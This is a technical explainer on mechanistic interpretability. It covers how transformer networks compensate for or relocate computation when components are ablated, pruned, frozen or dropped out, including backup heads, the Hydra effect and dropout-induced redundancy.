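# Where computation moves when some parts of a neural network are constrained

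## What does it mean for computation to move inside a network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps that depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so any two internal arrangements that produce the same outputs have the same loss. When engineers remove part of a network, freeze it or penalize its use, training can therefore often recover nearly the same outputs using the unconstrained parts.

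People constrain networks for several reasons. Pruning a network reduces the compute needed to run it, and freezing most of it can help it keep old skills while it learns a new one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, constrain a part so that a person can read it. They gain much less if the function they hoped to read has moved to a part they cannot read.

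Computation "moves" in a figurative sense when a function, such as copying a name from earlier in a text, depends on different parts in two networks, or on different parts of one network at two times. If the constraint applied from the first step of training, the function may never have depended on the constrained part. The claim is then that it would have done so without the constraint.

### The parts of a transformer

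Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum. After layer L the vector is

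h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers so far. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

An attention layer consists of several parallel attention heads, which are the only parts that carry information from one token position to another. A head's queries and keys determine where it reads by scoring how well the current token matches each earlier one. Its values and output projection determine what information it takes from those positions and in what form it adds that information to the residual stream. Constraining one pair leaves the other free, so a head with frozen queries and keys can still learn to carry new information from the same positions.

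An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer reads it and again before the final output. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). This matters for any penalty on large activations, because shrinking the whole vector leaves the normalized result almost unchanged.

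The additions in the formula are skip connections, which carry each layer's input around the layer unchanged and add it to the layer's output. If a layer is deleted, the next layer still receives the vector that entered the deleted one. One path bypasses every layer, running directly from the starting vector to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues associate this path with simple word-pair statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

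It is imprecise to say that a computation has moved "into the residual stream", because the stream, in Elhage and colleagues' words, "doesn't do any processing itself". Layer outputs are added together in the stream, but the heads, MLP layers and normalisation do all the selecting, comparing and transforming. An earlier layer can do the computation and write the result to the stream, which carries it past the constrained layer to a later component that reads it. The result stays in the stream until some layer cancels it by writing its negative. Finding the result in the stream beside a constrained layer therefore doesn't show which component produced it.

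The stream also connects constrained parts to unconstrained ones. Aguilar (2026) points out in *What Should We Freeze?* that a frozen neuron in a transformer reads a stream that other, trainable weights continue to alter. As its inputs drift, the neuron's output can change even though its weights stay the same.

### The constraints and what can follow from them

Five kinds of constraint recur in the experiments. Pruning deletes weights, neurons, heads or whole layers. A sparsity penalty adds a term to the loss that penalizes active neurons or nonzero weights, and stricter designs cap their number. Dropout switches off a new random set of units at each training step. Freezing holds some weights fixed while the rest train. A modularity penalty discourages connections between groups of neurons, with the aim of making each group perform a different function.

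Some models can continue repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B they predict C. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in small transformers to a pair of heads. One copies information about each token to the position after it, and the other, an induction head, uses that information to find what followed last time. If an engineer constrains the induction head, the model may stop predicting C, in which case the function is lost. Training may instead build the same ability in another head, which is relocation. Or the original head may keep doing the job in a form that the measure doesn't detect, for instance with a signal too weak to count as active. Finally, a second head may have been doing the same job all along, in which case the constraint disabled one of two copies and nothing moved.

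In all of these cases except outright loss, the model still predicts C. Tests of behaviour alone cannot separate them.

In compensation, other parts of a network offset the loss of a component in the same pass through the network, without any change to the weights. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gave this phenomenon its best-known name. Any ability to compensate is therefore already present in the trained network before anyone intervenes. Relocation requires the weights to change, either through further training or through training under the constraint from the start. An engineer who prunes a network and then retrains it gets a mixture of the two, and can separate them by measuring right after pruning and again after retraining.

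### Ablation, effects and probes

Researchers find out what depends on a component mainly by ablation. They replace the component's output with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and see what changes. The result depends on the choice of replacement. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement values from 15 other prompts and found that the results varied so widely that only the average result was informative.

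The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything downstream can respond to the missing component. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value. In a toy example from McGrath and colleagues, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u, and f is a backup that is 0 while x = u and switches to u otherwise. With u = 1, the output is 1. Setting x to 0 turns on the backup, so the output stays at 1 and the total effect is 0. If the backup is instead held at 0, the output drops to 0, so the direct effect is −1. The difference between the two effects measures how much other components compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made the same comparison for individual attention heads in real models, including one from the Pythia family of open research models, and found imperfect repair for many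 heads.

In a second version of the toy case, f = −x, so a later part always erases what x wrote. The output is 0 with or without x. The direct effect is again −1 and the total effect again 0, as with the backup, even though x never had any influence on the result here. Only the output distinguishes repair (1) from erasure (0).

Probing tests what information is present in part of a network. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from that part's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. A capable probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels as a baseline. Barez and colleagues add a caution directly relevant to relocation: if researchers erase the information a probe found and behaviour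 stays the same, they have not shown that the network ignored it, because another copy or pathway may have compensated.

A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers offer as the explanation of one behaviour. According to the same survey, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour, so some of the variation is usually unexplained even before anyone constrains part of the network.

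### Two paths to one output

The following example is an illustration and models no particular network. Two paths contribute amounts a and b to one output, which should equal 1. Training minimises

(1 − a − b)² + λ₁a² + λ₂b²,

where the first term is the error and λ₁ and λ₂ are the prices on using each path. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives λ₁a = 1 − a − b = λ₂b. The paths therefore share the work in inverse proportion to their prices: a : b = λ₂ : λ₁.

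| Situation | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.995 |
| λ₁ raised to 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.901 | 0.991 |
| Both penalties 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.952 |
| Both penalties 0.01, then path a deleted, no retraining | 0 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Path a deleted, path b retrained | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Raising the penalty on path a tenfold cuts that path's contribution by more than four fifths but lowers the output by only 0.004, a change that would be hard to notice from the output alone. Raising both penalties together lowers the output more but doesn't shift computation between the paths, so relocation here depends on the difference between the penalties. The last two rows show why timing matters. The paths can't compensate without retraining, so deleting path a halves the output until retraining lets path b take over.

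The example is simplified in that its penalties leave a single best answer. If both penalties are zero, every pair that adds up to 1 is equally good, and the outcome depends on the course of training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study this case with paths that are each a chain of matrices. Stronger paths grow faster, so at small learning rates (the size of each training step), a path with a tiny initial lead ends up carrying nearly everything. At large learning rates, training can't settle on the one-path solution because the loss rises too steeply around it, and the resulting oscillation shifts work to the other path. By their formulas, the switch occurs at a learning rate of 0.1 for two paths of 20 layers each and a target of 1. They saw the same pattern in a small nonlinear network. In these runs, the division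 of work changed with the learning rate even though neither path was constrained.

A temporary constraint can have lasting results too. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained a network with two four-layer paths and temporarily blocked learning in one of them. When the block covered the first 150 epochs (passes through the training data), the free path learned every feature of the task, and the blocked path learned none of them even after the block ended. A block from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference, and both paths ended with equal shares. According to the equations, this happens because each path learns in proportion to the remaining error, so once the free path has accounted for a feature, no error is left for the other path to learn it from. In a further run, Kleinman and colleagues also permanently removed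 one feature from the free path. The other path learned only that feature after its block ended.

This is one of the clearest cases of relocation in the literature because the networks are linear and the researchers could track each feature in each path, which nobody can do in a transformer.

### Why a claim of relocation needs a twin and several seeds

To show that a constraint moved a function, researchers need a second network with the same architecture, data and length of training but no constraint. Comparing a pruned and retrained model with the same model before pruning is weaker evidence, since the extra training might have moved the function even without the pruning. If the constraint applied from the start of training, there is no earlier unconstrained version to compare.

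Comparing the constrained model with one such twin is still not enough, because networks that differ only in their seed, the number that sets their random starting weights, often put the same function in different places. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one small Pythia model. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task. In another, the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. The two runs were 99 and 97 per cent accurate. If the first had been the twin and the second the constrained model, a reader could have wrongly concluded that the constraint spread the function over four more heads.

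The position of heads varies between training runs, as well as their number. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small transformers up to 50 times per architecture and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers often had their closest match in a neighbouring layer, so a head that seems to move from layer 5 to layer 6 under a constraint may only reflect ordinary variation. The comparison covers only where heads read, so two heads that match could still write different things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training in every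 run, around step 1,000, but their position in the network varied considerably.

Bali and colleagues also report that weight decay, a commonly used method for keeping weights small, made heads markedly more alike across seeds. A constraint may therefore change how much networks vary between seeds as well as where computation happens in them, so a fair test needs several seeds both with and without the constraint.

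Chance also affects the measurements. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared the effect of ablating selected heads with that of ablating randomly drawn heads from the same layers. In one Pythia model, the first random draw gave an effect of 36 per cent, while eight further draws averaged 8 per cent. Thresholds can also mislead. He and colleagues studied a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence step by step. They found that the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three between two saved points of an ordinary training run, because one set of three had just crossed the 90 per cent success rate they required.

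Aguilar's freezing experiments are a good model of how to control for this. The main experiment applied every treatment to each of nine seeds of a language model, so that treatments could be compared within each seed. One treatment froze weights chosen by a selection rule, and another froze an equal number chosen at random. Freezing the selected weights preserved more of the old skills in all nine pairs, with an average accuracy of 0.502, compared with 0.426 for random freezing. A claim that computation moved can meet the same standard if the function depends more on the unconstrained part than it does in the twins, and the increase is larger than the differences among the twins.

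Compensation is easier to establish because the weights do not change. Researchers can switch a component off and on repeatedly, using the intact network as the control.

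## What happens when a component is switched off and nothing is retrained?

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first documented compensation in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model from OpenAI, while explaining how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", because John is the giver. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this task, called indirect object identification, to a circuit of attention heads. Three of these heads, the name movers, write the correct name to the output. When the researchers switched off those three, the model still favoured the correct name because other heads in the circuit began to write it more strongly. They identified eight of these other heads and named them backup name movers.

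*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate for the name movers. It used the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Switching off the name movers lowers the average margin only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution to it rises from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether that rise sustains the margin, Gong and colleagues switched off the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, the total drop would therefore have been about 0.85, so the response prevented roughly two thirds of it.

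Backups are hard to find by ordinary ablation, because switching one off in the intact model changes little. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each of the other 141 heads twice, once with the name movers working and once with them off, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. For the best method that used only the intact model, the figure was 67 per cent. The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did about as much harm, their ranking placed the backup higher only 40 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

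GPT-2 Small's naming circuit may be an unusually clear case. Gong and colleagues also compared their ranking with measured repair in twelve tests covering four mechanisms. The ranking and the measured repair agreed in direction in eleven of the tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The name "backup" is misleading because the eight heads are already active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57 to the margin. Rushing and Nanda report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that, on more varied text, these heads sometimes move names even when nothing is switched off.

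### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation on a larger scale, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated whole layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt they followed the same steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the output of every attention and MLP layer.
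2. Multiply each output by the unembedding, keeping the final normalisation factor at its original value. The result is that layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.
3. Replace the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt, let the later layers respond, and measure every direct effect again.
4. Add up the changes in direct effect across the later layers. This sum is the compensation, which can then be compared with the direct effect that the ablation removed.

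In one example from McGrath and colleagues, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that many late MLP layers, which push the top answer's logit down in the intact model, pushed it down less after the ablation.

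When attention layers in the middle of the network were ablated, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The Hydra effect was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers suppressing the logit less, and hardly any came from other attention layers contributing more.

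DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect. The protocol measures contributions to only one logit, so it can't show whether layer 20 also replaced other information that layer 18 would have supplied to later layers.

### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary text from the models' training data instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct and total effects on the correct token's logit.

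Some of this repair involves no later head or neuron at all. The final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Heads that support the correct token tend to write in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing one usually makes the stream shorter. The new factor, S′, is then smaller than S, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the correct token's logit as

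Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. As an illustration, suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S is 2 per cent larger than S′. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A tiny change in length has hidden more than half of the loss, because it acts on the whole logit and the head supplied only a small part of it.

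How often the residual stream shrinks depends on the method of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, chosen because it shows the effect well, the normalisation factor fell on 91 per cent of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on every token when it was replaced with zero. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer came after this head, so only normalisation could have caused the rise.

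Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as rough. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100 per cent to get a usable average. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same 30 per cent as a share of the repair, which would be a smaller amount. In GPT-2 Small, normalisation doesn't explain most of the backups' growth in importance. The backups kept about 80 per cent of that growth when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their original values.

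Part of the remaining repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure neurons. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the final MLP layer. In Llama-7B, for example, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from text to text. For one head in a Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

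The amount of repair varied just as much. The network might barely compensate for a head's removal on one token but overcompensate on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

They offered a speculative explanation of the backup heads, called the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a signal to the residual stream that some task needs doing, such as copying a name. The first head that can do the task does it and writes a signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If that first head is ablated, the next capable head reads only the signal that the task needs doing, so it does the task instead. As evidence, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank when they fed its own output back into its input.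 As evidence against the hypothesis, they noted informally that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired.

### Layers that damp their predecessors

These experiments revealed erasure through ablation, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition in models running normally. They compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector that the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

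Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5 per cent of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21 per cent, and then strengthened. The pattern is also selective. When Patrawala and colleagues analysed how a layer responds to small changes in its input, they found that it cancelled changes in some directions almost completely and amplified changes in others by about half.

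Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition to it, shrinking it weakened the opposition, and the response was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output turned to point in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers. The results at other scales suggest that what looks like self-repair here may be one end of a response that operates all the time, although the researchers caution that a separate repair mechanism might be at work when the contribution is fully removed.

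This damping can't fully explain compensation, because two of the families, Phi and GPT-2, lack it, and the backup heads are in GPT-2.

### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the strongest case that compensation is this kind of standing response. They argue that certain later components oppose an earlier one at a fixed rate whenever the model runs, and that ablating the earlier component just removes what they were opposing. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only one measurement before and one after, so they varied the strength of the intervention.

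In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted, with one true and the other false. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

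Suppose a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about whether the statement is true. At −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is reversed. For example, suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner. The midpoint is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of λ = −2. Zero ablation here would reverse the signal and double it rather than removing it.

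Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later neurons and parts of attention heads, which they call directions, respond to each dose. A direction's contribution E is the amount by which the margin for the correct answer falls when they replace the direction's activation with the one it has on the partner statement. The core is under the matching intervention in both cases. A positive E means that the direction supports the correct answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Their proposed law is

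E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the direction's contribution at zero dose and γ is a fixed slope. They call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For a strong counterweight in the Qwen model, a neuron in layer 27, the fitted values are own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. The fitted line gives these contributions:

| Dose λ | State of the core | Neuron's contribution to the correct answer |
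|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −2.95 |
| 0 | Signal removed | −1.79 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | −0.63 |

This neuron opposes the correct answer at all three doses, but less strongly at each step. Removing the core's signal raises its contribution by 1.16, which a study based on ablation would count as repair even though the neuron never starts to help.

Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This count is weaker evidence for the law than it may seem, because a curved response could also have a nonzero slope and pass the test. The ratio of 52 to 16 is not an estimate for the whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words about truth and falsity.

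Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it by running the models at +½ and −½, which they had left out of the fit. The typical error was 9 per cent of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. But the test doses lie between the fitted ones, and joining the nearest measured points predicted the responses better than the fitted line did. The results therefore show that the response is smooth and roughly straight, but leave open whether a straight line is the right law. Beyond −1 the response usually levels off.

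Directions also tended to have steeper slopes, whether positive or negative, when their input weights aligned closely with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This fits a standing coupling, since the weights exist before any intervention. But the relationship isn't specific to slopes, because the same alignment predicted a direction's effect in the undisturbed model about equally well.

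Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 Small, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. They changed the two name movers in layer 9 and examined the circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, and the last had a curved response that became straight once they controlled another head it depended on. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that Callum McDougall and colleagues had already described, which suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest, −0.13, belonged to a backup name mover. The seven also include the third original name mover, in layer 10. This head normally does the job but responds in the same way as the supposed backups, which is another reason to doubt that the backups are a separate kind of component.

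Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response for three example neurons, in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, because changing a neuron to its partner's value replaces a signal instead of deleting it, and the residual stream need not shrink. In several of these tests it grew. Ahmad and colleagues say their limit does not apply to deletion, and they did not calculate one for GPT-2 Small.

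### Release or takeover

If this account is right, compensation recruits nothing. Whether it also rules out talk of computation moving depends on which component is responding.

Both sides accept that the trained weights already contain the capacity to respond, but they disagree about whether the responding components were already active. For GPT-2 Small, most of the evidence favours Ahmad and colleagues' view that they were. The backups contribute to the answer in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues themselves found that the backups' response grows as more name movers are removed. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup would look identical to an irrelevant head until the main heads were removed. This is a good reason to use their method, but the known backups aren't perfectly dormant. Gong and colleagues' test of holding the backups at their original outputs doesn't settle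 the matter, because it would block either a switch or the release of a standing opposition.

Some components can still take over work. A negative slope means only that a direction contributes more as the core's signal fades. The contribution may still be negative, as with the Qwen neuron, or it may be positive and growing, as with the backup heads, whose support for the correct name triples. When an erasure neuron subtracts less, the model still reaches the answer because of what other components were already writing. A backup head that writes "Mary" more strongly supplies part of what the name movers used to supply, so the output depends on it more than before. In an appendix, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict comes to depend on these directions once they suppress the core.

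"Moving" is therefore a poor description of repair by normalisation, erasure neurons or damping layers. It is defensible in a limited sense for backup heads, because several heads share a task and how much each contributes changes when some are switched off. The Hydra effect combines both kinds of repair, in proportions that depend on the layer.

The dose account also has gaps. Its evidence comes from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and from ten heads in one small model. The result for those heads is somewhat fragile, because without the measurements at the normal dose, two of the heads no longer pass the test and a head that the intervention cannot reach begins to pass. The law also holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and ordinary ablations often fall outside that range. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses produced by replacing a name mover's output with its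 average, 40 per cent of sentence pairs fell outside the range for one head and 8 per cent for the other.

Self-repair may look so noisy partly because doses vary. A replacement taken from a prompt of the same class barely changes the signal, while one from the opposite class reverses it, so the measured repair would vary widely between draws even if every slope were fixed. This explanation is plausible for paired prompts, but Rushing and Nanda measured their noise on ordinary text, where a sentence has no natural partner to define a dose, and nobody has yet tested it there.

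Some components may be true backups that become active only after an ablation. A head of this kind would have no measurable slope in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues state that their results do not rule out such a head.

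## Does training with dropout create spare copies?

Dropout switches off random units at every training step, and the network uses all of its units after training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 10 per cent. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues reported finding backup name movers in GPT-2 and hypothesised that dropout had trained the model to cope with faulty parts.

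Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, at a rate of 50 per cent, to stop units from co-adapting, which means becoming useful only in combination with particular other units. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) reason that a network that can't rely on any one combination of units might build several independent pathways to the same fact.

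When a constraint is fixed, training can move computation to the parts of the network that remain free. Ordinary dropout makes every unit equally likely to be off at the next step, so no unit is reliably available. This favors spreading a function across units instead of moving it.

### Why dropout penalises concentration

The pressure is easy to calculate for a single linear unit, which computes y = Σ wᵢxᵢ and should match a target t. During training, dropout keeps each input with probability q and divides the inputs it keeps by q, so that the average output stays the same. Input i enters the sum as mᵢxᵢ/q, where mᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Since mᵢ has mean q and variance q(1−q), mᵢ/q has mean 1 and variance (1−q)/q. The expected squared error is the error of the average output plus the output's variance, and the variances of independent inputs add up. If ŷ is the output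 under dropout, then

E[(t − ŷ)²] = (t − y)² + ((1−q)/q) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalizes the square of each input's contribution, so one large contribution adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total. Suppose n copies of an input all equal 1 and their weights sum to 1. The penalty is smallest when each weight is 1/n, and it then equals ((1−q)/q)/n. With q = 0.9, the penalty is 0.111 for one copy, 0.056 for two and 0.011 for ten.

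This is the earlier two-path example with the same penalty on both paths. In the row where both penalties are 0.1, which corresponds to a dropout rate of about 9 per cent, the two paths contributed equally.

The formula penalises relying on only a few inputs, but it doesn't specifically reward duplicates. Two inputs that carry different evidence for the same answer reduce the penalty just as well as two identical ones.

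A linear unit can't react when an input goes missing, but a later layer in a deep network can. A backup could then supply the whole answer whenever the main component is off. With 10 per cent dropout, both are off 1 per cent of the time, so the expected squared error is about 0.01 (ignoring the rescaling), compared with 0.056 for two equal copies. A network trained with dropout would therefore gain more from a reactive backup than from splitting the work evenly, if training can find such a backup.

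### Robustness without duplication

Whether dropout produces copies depends on what counts as a copy. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, distinguish two properties of a layer. Its redundancy is the number of neurons that can each supply a typical piece of information alone. Its vulnerability is the number of neurons that the information can't survive losing. They calculate both from mutual information, which measures how much one set of variables reveals about another:

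redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y)

vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other neurons) / I(X; Y).

Here Y is the correct label, X is the whole layer and Xᵢ is one neuron. Each term in the second sum is what a neuron adds once all the others are known. For three neurons, the extreme cases look like this:

| How the neurons hold the information | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a full copy | 3 | 0 |
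| Only one has it | 1 | 1 |
| All three are needed | 0 | 3 |
| Any two are enough, one alone is useless | 0 | 0 |

The last case is robust without containing any copies of the message. For example, the message could be the height of a straight line at position 0, and three neurons could hold the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3. Any two of those heights determine the line, and therefore the message, but one alone leaves the slope unknown.

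Gutknecht and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, ten times each from different starting weights. Three of the hidden layers had five neurons each. In the dropout versions, they silenced one random neuron of a chosen layer in every pass. This cut the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and barely changed the network's accuracy. Removing one neuron after training lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average in the dropout layers and by 2.8 to 16.9 per cent in the ordinary ones. Redundancy rose only moderately, in the first of the three layers, so the dropout networks gained this robustness with few extra copies.

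The removal test repeats the damage applied to the networks during training, so it doesn't show how well they would work with two neurons removed at once. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) argues that dropout should protect a network only against losing up to the fraction of units dropped in training.

Storing spare copies is also an inefficient way to protect against dropout. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) treats a layer as a noisy communication channel. A layer that could carry an amount C of information without noise can still reliably carry about C(1−D) at dropout rate D if its code corrects errors, so 10 per cent dropout reduces capacity by about a tenth. Storing everything twice would use up half the capacity, and an item would still be lost whenever dropout turned off both copies. In the paper's error-correcting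 code, neurons take part in several features at once, which makes individual neurons harder to interpret.

Other experiments found more duplication. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons at dropout rates from 0 to 50 per cent. In one task the network had to copy one of two input bits, and in the other it had to report whether the bits differed. In both tasks, dropout raised the redundancy of the hidden layers, this time measured between pairs of neurons and the next layer. Networks trained with dropout on the copying task could lose over half their neurons before performance suffered. Those trained to compare the bits stayed fragile when the researchers started by removing the neurons that were informative mainly in combination with others,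 because dropout at these rates had not produced adequate spares for those neurons.

*RED* (2021) comes closest to counting duplicates directly, because its compression method merges redundant neurons. The method removed more parameters on average when an image classifier had been trained with dropout on its last layer, although the results varied widely over ten runs. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that the neurons of image classifiers formed more clearly separated groups after dropout training. Duplicates with the same connections could produce such groups, but so could sets of neurons with different functions.

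### Fewer features

If dropout does make each feature occupy more neurons, a network of fixed size should have room for fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this in small networks that computed several parity functions, which ask whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a longer list of features with few active at a time. From each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, they calculated an effective number of features,

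F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Ten equally active features give F = 10, while one dominant feature and nine faint ones give a value close to 1.

Dropout lowered F steadily, by up to half, with the largest drops in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant encoding used up the space, but they did not measure how many neurons each feature occupied. Accuracy fell along with F, so some networks may simply have failed to learn part of the task. *Superposition and Dropout* studied even smaller models and also found that dropout generally reduced superposition (the storage of features as overlapping directions), with exceptions when the features differed in importance.

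### Dropping whole layers

Dropout can also remove entire layers. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, dropped random transformer layers during training, a method they named LayerDrop. They then deleted every other layer of a 16-layer language model. Without retraining, the remaining eight layers reached a perplexity of 20.78, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 21 equally likely tokens. Further training improved this only to 20.56, so the remaining layers could already do nearly everything they could do after retraining. Transformers trained without LayerDrop performed poorly when every other layer was deleted. Even with LayerDrop, deleting consecutive layers was harmful, especially the first or last half of the model, so the two halves were not spare copies of each other.

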